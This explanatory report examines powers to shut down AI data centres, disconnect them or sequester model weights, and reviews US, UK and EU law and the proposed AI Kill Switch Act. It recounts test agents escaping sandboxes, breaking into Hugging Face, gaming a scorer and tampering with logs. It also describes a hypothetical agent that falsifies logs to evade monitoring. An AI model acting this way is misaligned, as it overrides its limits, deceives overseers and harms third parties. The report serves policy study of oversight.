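# Powers to shut down data centres: stop orders, network disconnection and the sequestration of AI model weights

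## What does it mean to shut down a data centre, disconnect it or sequester its weights?

An AI data centre is a building or campus of buildings that houses the computers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. In 2026, American legislators and researchers proposed several schemes for stopping such a facility in an emergency, mostly under the name "AI kill switch". Some would let government officials give the order, and draft AI treaties raise the possibility of an international body giving it instead. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objected that lawmakers want such switches but leave it unclear who would use them, what they would do and when using them would be justified.

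"Shutting down" a data centre can refer to at least three separate powers. A stop order is a binding instruction to halt a model, a training run or a whole facility. Network disconnection cuts some or all of a facility's data links to the outside, though the machines inside may stay on. Sequestration need not involve deleting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), but places them under outside control so that nobody can run, copy or alter them without permission.

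### The parts of an AI data centre

Chips do the calculating in a data centre. An ordinary data centre, the kind that hosts websites and email, relies mainly on general-purpose processors (CPUs). An AI data centre relies on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar specialised chips, and may need tens of thousands of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing*. One advanced GPU can draw 1,000 watts at full load, about four times as much as a typical CPU, and all of that electricity turns into heat. The chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks. A single closet-sized rack of Nvidia hardware costs about $1 million, according to an engineer cited in Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026).

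The rest of the building powers, connects or cools those racks. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Energy demand from AI* that servers use around 60% of a modern data centre's electricity. Storage systems use about 5% and networking equipment up to 5%. Cooling uses from about 7% at efficient large sites to over 30% at less efficient ones.

A data centre has an internal network and outside links, and cutting the outside links leaves the internal network working. The internal network joins the chips so that thousands of them can work on one job. OpenAI says the fibre-optic cable at its campus in Abilene, Texas, could circle the Earth 16 times (Fortune, 2026). The outside links are a far smaller set of connections that carry traffic to users, the internet and other sites.

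Electricity usually comes from the local utility over the public grid. Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026), in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, describe two other arrangements. A data centre company can sign a purchase agreement with a particular power plant, though the electricity still arrives over the grid, or it can buy or build a plant that feeds the site directly, "behind the meter". One analysis they cite found that a quarter of planned data centre capacity was intended to use behind-the-meter power, very little of which was running by mid-2026. Batteries and backup generators stand by for outages, so cutting the grid supply may not turn a data centre off. The Axios reporter counted almost 40 diesel generators at one building.

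The industry measures data centres in megawatts because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. A site drawing 100 megawatts around the clock uses as much electricity as about 80,000 average American households.

### Who controls what

A company may build a data centre for its own use. Many others rent space, equipment or services in a colocation centre, which another firm owns and runs, usually for several tenants. In AI policy, a "developer" is the firm that made the model, but in the property trade it is a firm that secures land and permits and manages construction, as in the law firm Foley's survey of the industry (2026). The operator runs the building or the cloud service, and a tenant is any customer whose systems run there.

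| Part | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|
| The model and its weights | Developer, or a customer that holds its own copy |
| Chips, storage and internal network | Cloud provider, or a developer or tenant with its own hardware |
| Outside links | Network carriers, internet exchanges and the building's operator |
| Grid supply | Electric utility and grid operator |
| Backup power and cooling | The building's operator |

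The Abilene campus shows how widely the ownership and use of a data centre can be split. The infrastructure company Crusoe developed the eight buildings in a joint venture with the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital (Crusoe, 2025). According to press reports quoted by Siegler, Oracle was leasing the site for 15 years, buying the Nvidia chips and leasing the computing power to OpenAI. In its November 2026 directory entry, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the research group Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user, and notes that Oracle does not operate the facility. Epoch AI puts the campus at 824 megawatts of power for computing equipment, with as much computing capacity as about a million of Nvidia's older H100 chips.

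An order to "shut down OpenAI's data centre" at Abilene could be addressed to several companies. OpenAI can stop its own models. Oracle can presumably switch off its chips whether or not OpenAI agrees. The firm that runs the buildings controls the electrical rooms and the cooling. The utility controls only the grid connection, and the campus also has its own gas-fired plant.

Other large projects divide ownership and operation differently, and the company the public associates with a model may own neither the building nor the chips. Meta owns only 20% of Hyperion, the giant site it is building in Louisiana, according to Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026). The trade directory Baxtel reported in November 2026 that TensorWave will install and operate 457 megawatts of capacity across several American sites under a six-year agreement, with OpenAI as the only tenant.

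### Weights, training, inference and checkpoints

Training produces a model. Computers process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's numbers, called weights, a little at a time until its outputs improve. During a long training run, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which the run can resume after a fault. Inference, also called serving the model, means running the trained model to produce answers or actions.

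A model's weights are small compared with the machinery around them. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or about four and a half bits per parameter. They would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and copying them over a link of ten gigabits per second would take about 21 minutes at full speed.

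Anyone with a model's files and enough hardware can run it. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that people who download Kimi K3 can modify it, fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) and run it on their own machines. Serving a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, that a dangerous model could therefore run at many places too small to have trained it, and that those places are harder to spot. Even an authority that knew every large training campus would not know every place where a model might be running.

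### One building, three powers

Suppose a developer serves a model from one hall of a colocation building, using a cloud provider's chips. A hospital group keeps its patient records in the next hall, and a payroll firm rents a few racks down the corridor.

A stop order ends the computation. If it covers only the model, the cloud provider stops the model's processes, and the chips sit idle or are used for other work. An order covering the whole building also shuts down other services hosted there, such as hospital records and payroll. In both cases the weights stay on the disks, and the developer can load them again once the order lapses. Similarly, a developer ordered to stop a training run would lose only the work done since the last checkpoint.

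Disconnection cuts off outside contact but leaves the chips running. Users lose access to the model at once. If the model was acting as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps through outside accounts and websites, it can no longer reach them. It could keep working on whatever it can reach inside the hall, and a training run with its data on site would continue almost unaffected. Whether the hospital also loses its connection depends on whether somebody cuts the link at the switch that serves the one hall or at the fibre where it enters the building.

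Sequestration governs what happens to the model afterwards. An authority might encrypt the stored weights and split the key among several holders so that none could unlock them alone. The chips and network keep running, other tenants are unaffected, and the developer can serve a different model from the same data centre straight away. But if the sequestered model is already running, the chips' memory holds a copy of its weights, and encrypting the stored file doesn't affect that copy. In practice, sequestration therefore needs an accompanying stop order. It must also cover checkpoints, backups and any fine-tuned versions, because otherwise the developer still has a slightly older or slightly different model that works about as well.

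None of the three powers, used on this one building, touches a copy of the model that is running somewhere else.

Shutting down a model is harder when its developer has licensed it to another company. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that fine-tunes a licensed model and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation centre. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no operational control over the fine-tuned model or the hardware it runs on. If the developer received a stop order, it would be unable to shut down either.

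### Levels, owners and the breadth of an action

The fullest attempt to put these choices in order is *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and three co-authors. It defines a kill switch as a means of rapidly shutting down processes that an organisation believes are contributing to a harmful event. Refineries and chemical plants have long had such systems. The CSET team argues that an AI kill switch could sit at many "intervention levels", from the hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications through which a model acts.

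Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties that have technical control of the switch and can carry out an order. The owner need not be the firm that developed or owns the technology. At the Abilene campus, the utility, the operator of the buildings and Oracle would control different switches, some of which could be used without OpenAI's consent.

Actions at each level can also be narrow or broad. On the network, an engineer can block one internet address temporarily or break the connections among a great many. In the physical infrastructure, an engineer can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Broader actions tend to do more collateral damage, so it is hard to judge how drastic an order is from its level alone. For example, cutting power to one rack may disrupt fewer people than a network block that affects every tenant of a cloud provider.

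Which measure to use depends on the incident. Blocking a criminal's address, restricting his access to the service or disconnecting certain chips may be enough to stop him misusing a commercial model. An agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and coordination among their owners. Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses in six steps, with the electricity grid as the last. Feldgoise and colleagues list what an authority would have to find out before giving an order: where the incident originates, which mechanism or combination would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them, and how to verify the result. In the shared building, the authority would need to know which hall and racks are involved and which firm's night staff to call.

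The scheme is useful mainly because a proposal that uses it must specify a level, an owner and an action. It fits sequestration less well because its definition concerns processes already under way, not files stored on a disk.

The difficulty of these measures depends heavily on how many sites are involved. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a cut-off switch for a single site is "probably technically trivial": "You literally unplug a cable." He called doing it worldwide almost impossible. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* also reported that the strongest systems cannot be unplugged at a single point, because they run across many computers.

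### Inspecting and commanding

An outside authority can have the right to inspect a data centre without the right to stop its operations. An inspectorate, meaning an international body with a treaty right to enter and check facilities, might count chips, read logs, examine seals and report what it found, and governments would then decide what to do. An inspectorate with the power to give orders could issue the stop order itself, and the operator, or the national authority over the operator, would have to obey.

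Proposals often combine two functions, gathering information about data centres and exercising command over them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) groups measures that would "monitor or restrict" data centres under one heading. Classifying a site's workloads from external measurements only yields information, while the same list's chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips change what the site can do. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, published by the campaign group ControlAI, clearly proposes command, since it would let a government regulator with evidence of an emergency "pull the plug" on several companies at once.

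The power to shut down a data centre also makes mistakes more harmful. If an inspector who can only report misreads a log, other people can catch the error before anyone acts on it. An inspector who can order the building off could, through the same error, cut off a hospital whose systems run in the next hall. But a body that can only report has to wait for governments to read its reports and act, which is a serious weakness if the emergency unfolds in hours.

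Legal authority over a data centre does not guarantee physical control of it. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them, or 48% when weighted by investment. The American government might therefore claim legal authority over many data centres abroad, alongside the claims of the host states. They write that whether such a claim leads to control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. They see operators as possible record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers, and an international body would probably need them in all three roles because it would have no staff of its own on site.

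## Which emergencies could a shutdown stop, and which could it not?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The models ran on OpenAI's own computers, so shutting them down was about as easy as it is likely to be in an AI emergency. Even so, OpenAI took its first containment measures on 20 July, twelve days after the agents first reached the public internet on 8 July. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the breakout for eleven of those days.

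### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with no direct internet access, and turned off some safeguards to show the models' full abilities. Two models took part in the intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The research model did most of the damage. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and agents stuck on those 198 began looking for the answers elsewhere.

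The agents shared what they found on a message board they improvised inside a service that OpenAI provided for downloading software. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators. Some agents exploited a flaw in the same service to reach the internet and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. They used login credentials that people had left exposed online, and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run code on 41 of the company's production workers, the units that process datasets. They went from controlling one worker to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

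Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It revoked the affected credentials, informed law enforcement and told the public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged odd behaviour by agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Staff stopped the evaluation and compared findings with Hugging Face on 20 July. The credentials in the agents' files included two that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack.

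The shutdown then happened in stages. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six groups of processes that the models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled the 311 repositories that made up the message board. That day they also cut the research environment's outbound network access. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything using the research model's family and locked down the weights. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model, including its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which staff had overlooked because it handled little traffic. OpenAI needed ten days from the alert to find every copy, even though it was acting on its own property and did not have to obtain a court order or persuade a reluctant operator.

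OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the download service to communicate, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked the service offline, OpenAI found that they had gained administrator control. It took the service down, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents were on the internet the next day.

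An outside authority able to shut down OpenAI's systems instantly and completely would have had no clear reason to do so before 20 July, a week after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended. To act sooner, it would have needed access to OpenAI's internal alerts and someone willing to take them more seriously than the on-call staff did.

Turning off the models also doesn't remove what they have left behind. The agents had launched part of the attack from a container rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, whose own infrastructure "was not compromised in any way", Fortune (2026) reported. They had also planted a script at Hugging Face that checked for new commands every five seconds. Once the models stop, such a script receives no more instructions from them, but somebody else could still use it. On 19 July agents running a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left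 in a cache and used them to regain administrator access.

The agents' motives made them easier to stop. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a universal cheat for the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, partly by tampering with logs. One of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors saw, and that it found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers, so people could trust what they saw once they looked. A system that hid its activity from people would be much harder to stop.

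### The Brown ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, the Brown University white paper of October 2026, addresses that harder case. Colgan and colleagues order the possible responses from the most precise to the most costly. They use "deployer" to mean the firm that puts a model to use, which may not be the firm that made it.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
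| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection and cancelling of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
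| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | One missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

In July, OpenAI failed at the first step on the list for weeks, and then needed only the second and third. The grid matters only when every step above it has failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen: the developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons; it may be unable to act; the system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it; or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

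A capable system might cause all of these failures by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people responsible. All four occurring at once would then be "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange". Five safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in 100,000 times if their failures are independent. If one adversary is working to defeat all five, that calculation understates the risk.

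In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm runs a licensed model on leased capacity and has fine-tuned it into an agent for commercial cyber operations. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It begins extracting payments presented as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. Meanwhile it feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

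The second and third rungs fail here, since nobody can cancel credentials they don't know about and the developer cannot shut the agent down. The paper deliberately considers a moderately dangerous system, on the reasoning that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. In this middle case, the law still binds everyone, and the harm is serious enough that somebody will want to cut the power.

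Cutting power from the grid might not be necessary, though. The colocation operator and the deploying firm are both ordinary businesses with good reason to cooperate once they understand what is happening, and the operator could switch off the leased racks while leaving the rest of the building running. But for most of the story, neither knows that anything is wrong. The example therefore makes a stronger case for outside monitoring, which the agent cannot falsify, than for a power switch.

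Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a power shutdown order could fail in the United States. These include the difficulty of physically finding the agent, on-site backup power, which kept data centres running in two recent events, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power both swiftly and lawfully. They see the courts as the realistic route if the firms don't act voluntarily, and the grid as "at best a weak backstop". They also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

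They add that, at every rung, a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it, decide on an order and carry it out. In July, detection alone took eleven days.

### Why a running model is hard to find

An agent can move more easily if it needs little hardware, and running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word. As a rule of thumb, generating one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each parameter (a number set during training) that the model uses. Training on one token takes about six, because it also requires working backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter.

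Suppose a model uses N parameters for each token and trains on D tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, and generating one token takes about 2 × N, so training takes about as much computation as generating 3 × D tokens. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, that is 60 trillion tokens, which a single agent writing 100 tokens a second would take about 19,000 years to produce.

A developer needs a campus full of chips to finish training a model in months, but running one copy mainly requires enough memory to hold the weights. The weights of Kimi K3, the openly released Chinese model, take up 1.56 terabytes. They would fit in the memory of one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which hold about 2.3 terabytes in total. Such a server draws roughly 15 kilowatts, as much as five electric kettles. The computing equipment at OpenAI's campus in Abilene has about 55,000 times as much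 power.

Commercial AI services fill whole data centres only because they answer millions of people at once. A rogue copy would have no customers to serve, so it would not need a whole data centre. Running a thousand agents would still take more hardware than running one, so closing the large sites could limit how much a rogue AI did even if a few copies survived elsewhere.

An authority can find a training campus from its construction, power supply and chip orders. A single server running a model looks like any other server, so investigators would have to trace it through customer accounts, payments and network traffic. In the Brown example, the account belongs to a legitimate firm that pays its bills.

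### From one campus to many computers

A facility shutdown works best against a training run at one large site. The authority knows where the site is, and the chips have to work together, so switching off the site halts the run. The developer keeps its checkpoints and could resume later, perhaps somewhere else. A shutdown can also respond to misconduct already under way, because a model can reach outside systems well before its developer considers it finished. The first misconduct that OpenAI describes happened during training, on 13 May, when an agent with permitted web access used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face token to look for a file it needed.

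A model that its developer serves from many sites is harder to stop by closing individual data centres. The software that distributes users' requests can send them to whichever sites remain open, so an authority would have to close every site at nearly the same time. Ordering the developer to withdraw the model everywhere would be far quicker. Orders to close individual sites become useful if the developer refuses or has lost control of its systems. The sites are known because the developer has contracts for them, but some may be in countries where the orders have no force.

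The next case is a copy on hardware that the developer doesn't know about, perhaps because a licensee moved it or a thief took the weights. Switching off the right rack would stop that copy, but someone would have to find the rack before the system moved on. OpenAI overlooked a running checkpoint inside its own research environment for six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down. An outside inspector looking for an unregistered copy in a rented hall would start with much less information than OpenAI had.

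A model cannot be recalled once its weights have been openly released. Nobody has a full list of the people who have downloaded Kimi K3, for example, and most of them have done nothing wrong. Shutting down Moonshot AI, the company that made the model, would not affect their copies. A government can still order an individual operator to stop running a harmful agent built on it.

If an AI system runs on personal computers, there is no facility to close. Smaller models fit on one machine, but the largest are still hard to run this way. Just holding Kimi K3's weights would take about a hundred computers with 16 gigabytes of memory each, and the model would barely run because home internet connections are much slower than a data centre's internal network.

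The program that holds an agent's instructions, memory and passwords is small and can move between computers in seconds, while the model it relies on may still be running in a data centre. Stopping the model would then stop the agent wherever its program had gone, unless the program could switch to another model. Colgan and colleagues warn that some agents already "seem to be able to transfer rapidly to almost any device", and exclude such agents from their analysis.

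### The British objection

Governments have already argued over how useful a kill switch is if it works in only one country. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI, the campaign group that helped him with it, says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that more than ten MPs from several parties support the amendment. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords also called for emergency powers.

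The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch". The Cabinet Office said on 11 September 2026 that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). The main objection is that many of the systems Britain might need to stop are abroad. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he understood the decision because a single country's switch would not be feasible without the cooperation of providers and the whole infrastructure behind them (Monitor, 2026, *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*). Hale (2026) put the point more bluntly in the headline *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US*.

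Sobel's argument starts from a different emergency. In June he told the Commons that Britain had no sovereign ability to "pull the plug" if an AI system launched a dangerous cyber-attack or took over the country's data centres (*Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2026). In a September speech reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons, he warned of superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, as a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The fact that other systems are abroad is no reason to do without a switch for those in Britain.

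A British shutdown power would matter most if a dangerous system depended on hardware in Britain. That includes any British site where somebody trains or runs a powerful model, but it covers fewer emergencies than the phrase "kill switch" suggests, especially since the largest AI campuses are American. If an American company serves a model to British users from a British data centre, closing the building could simply move the traffic to Ireland or Virginia. If an agent attacks British hospitals from a server abroad, a British order could disconnect the infected machines in Britain but could not shut down the agent.

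The objection is also a reason for countries to act together. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently unite behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). An agreement to carry out one another's stop orders would let a government stop a model served from several member states. It would do much less about unregistered servers, publicly downloaded copies of the model or data centres in countries that had not joined.

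### Measures of last resort

In a RAND paper that he calls a preliminary exploration, Vermeer examined three technical options for use against a rogue AI system that has already spread around the world. One is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by exploding a nuclear weapon far above the ground. The pulse can damage power grids and electronics over a very wide area, including the electronics in hospitals and water systems. Another nuclear state might also mistake the explosion for the start of an attack.

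No single body can shut down the global internet, because it consists of thousands of separately owned networks. A shutdown would stop payments and deliveries, and cut communications among the people responding to the emergency. Copies of the AI system would keep running on their own machines and could resume contact when the connections came back.

The third option is to send specialised AI tools after the rogue system. This would do less damage to bystanders if it worked, but somebody would have to build the tools in advance and keep them under control.

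In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) divides catastrophic incidents into those where regaining control would be "extremely costly" and those where it would be "impossible". A worldwide internet shutdown is, at best, a response to the first kind. For the second, he recommends immediate spending on resilience to reduce the number of systems that an AI could attack.

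## What can governments order today, and what would the new bills add?

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have no law written specifically for shutting down an AI data centre, but their governments can do a good deal with laws made for other purposes. In June 2026, a letter about exports was enough to make Anthropic, a leading American AI company, switch off two of its most advanced models.

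### The American export order

Anthropic announced on 12 June that it was disabling access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government had told the company to suspend access for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic cut off every customer to make sure it complied.

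The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its most likely legal basis. That act lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. The order to Anthropic was far broader, covering every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic said officials were worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safety controls. The company said the weaknesses were minor and also present in other models.

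The government can issue an export order quickly, without waiting for a disaster. But export law governs who receives a technology. A training run involves no export, and an agent attacking American hospitals from an American data centre may not involve one either. As Anthropic described it, the order also didn't require the company to stop running the models. A company able to verify its customers' nationality might have kept serving Americans. Just Security warned that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have only one-off private directives, which leave the public unsure what the threat is.

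Customers outside the United States lost the models too, and their own governments had no say. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told Kelly that reliance on foreign technology gives other countries "an effective kill switch" over British infrastructure. In a survey by the privacy company Proton, 74% of respondents said they worried about losing access to services. Both companies sell alternatives to American providers, but the worry is easier to understand after the June order.

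Outside export law, American officials would mostly need a court order or the company's cooperation, as Colgan and colleagues found for the power supply.

### The European power over models

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest power now in force to take a model away from its users. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. Article 93 lets it request that a model's provider comply with the act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider ignores the request, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

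Restricting a model limits how the provider may offer it. Withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall targets what customers already have. If a company serves its model online, withdrawal and recall have much the same effect, because the company closes the connection in either case. If people have downloaded the weights, a recall can achieve very little.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission act where "necessary and appropriate". To require measures against a risk, the Commission must also have evaluated the model, and the evaluation must have raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, roughly one with large-scale effects across the EU. Article 93 doesn't set this extra condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Before it decides, the Commission can demand documents, test the model and hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The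 act has no separate procedure for an emergency that unfolds in hours.

Article 93 lets the Commission restrict a model's availability in the EU, but not close the data centre that runs it. Suppose an American company uses a data centre in Ireland to serve a model to customers in Europe and Asia. The Commission could require the company to stop offering the model in the EU, but the same chips could go on running it for customers in Asia, and the firm that operates the building would receive no order. An order to close the site would have to be made under Irish law. The Commission's power also covers a model that runs entirely in Virginia, as long as its provider offers it in the EU, but using that power would not shut down the machines there.

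The act also excludes research, testing and development on a model before its release, and the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July had not been released. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the act uses that phrase for trials that a company plans, and nobody at OpenAI planned the agents' days on the open internet. A lawyer might still argue that those days counted as such testing.

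### Emergency regulations in Britain

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already gives British ministers a very broad power to make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or the country's security. Ministers can use these regulations to ban activities and confiscate property, so they could probably order a data centre to shut down.

Ministers would have to draft the regulations during the emergency and be satisfied that ordinary law was too slow or too weak. They might then find that the operator had no safe way to comply, or that nobody in government knew whom to call. The regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

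### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would replace improvised orders with a permanent power. The Secretary of Homeland Security would hold this power and act through the director of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency.

The bill would apply to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US market prices for cloud computing. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for one of Nvidia's H100 chips, that is 50 million chip-hours. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, which has the computing capacity of about a million H100s, could supply that in roughly two days. Because the threshold is set in dollars, halving the price of cloud computing would double the amount a developer could use before the law applied.

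A company would have to meet three conditions. It must operate such a system or a product that incorporates one, offer it to others through an online service or similar means, and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that, so the thresholds could soon change.

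These conditions cover the large AI companies but exclude most other parties that might control a dangerous model. A firm that only owns the building, rents out chips or supplies electricity would have no duties. The mid-sized firm in the Brown University example, which turned a licensed model into a criminal agent on leased computers, would also have none because its revenue would be too small. The original developer might well be covered, but it could not switch off a copy on someone else's machines.

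The bill is less clear about models that a large company uses only internally, which earn no revenue and have no outside users. OpenAI, for example, would presumably qualify as a covered entity through its commercial models, and the bill would then require it to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". That wording seems broad enough to include an unreleased model that cost enough to develop.

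### Four kinds of incident

The Secretary could give an order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
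- the system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Examples of the last kind include altering safety restrictions, subverting a monitor and gaining access to the system's own weights, all without authorisation.

Only the second kind requires any harm. Read literally, the fourth could include a coding assistant that deletes a customer's failing test to make its own work appear to pass. The main protection against overreaction is that the Secretary's order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

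In another respect the trigger is narrow, because officials could not use it against a danger that had yet to cause an incident. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), complained that Commerce had "to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models and presented the bill as an answer. But the government's reported worry in June was that people could get round the models' safety controls, which is a risk rather than an incident. The bill mentions a "credible risk" only when describing the controls that the Secretary should consider making companies build. An administration in the same position would probably use export law again.

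### An incident that began in a test

Each of the four kinds of incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is sensible because developers should be free to see how a model misbehaves without risking a government order each time, but it causes problems when a test has effects outside the test environment.

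The bill might not address the break-in at Hugging Face, although Lieu's office said it would. The agents that broke in were taking a test that OpenAI had set them. A company in OpenAI's position could argue that everything the agents did was part of structured testing, and therefore that no covered incident took place and the Secretary had no power to act. The bill's printed text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters may not have considered such a case.

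The government would have a good reply on red-teaming. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once its agents were running code on another company's computers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require it to be controlled. A court might side with the government, but an official with a few hours to decide would have to guess how it would rule.

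The attack would also have to match one of the four kinds. Nobody died, and $100 million is a high bar for cleanup costs. OpenAI said it found little evidence that the agents had tried to thwart human reviewers, which weakens the case for concealment. Loss of control fits best, because the agents pursued a goal nobody had intended. But the bill repeats the testing exclusion in its definition of loss of control, so the government would have to win the same argument there.

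Congress could fix this with one sentence ending the exclusion as soon as a system acts on any computer outside its test environment.

### What the Secretary could order

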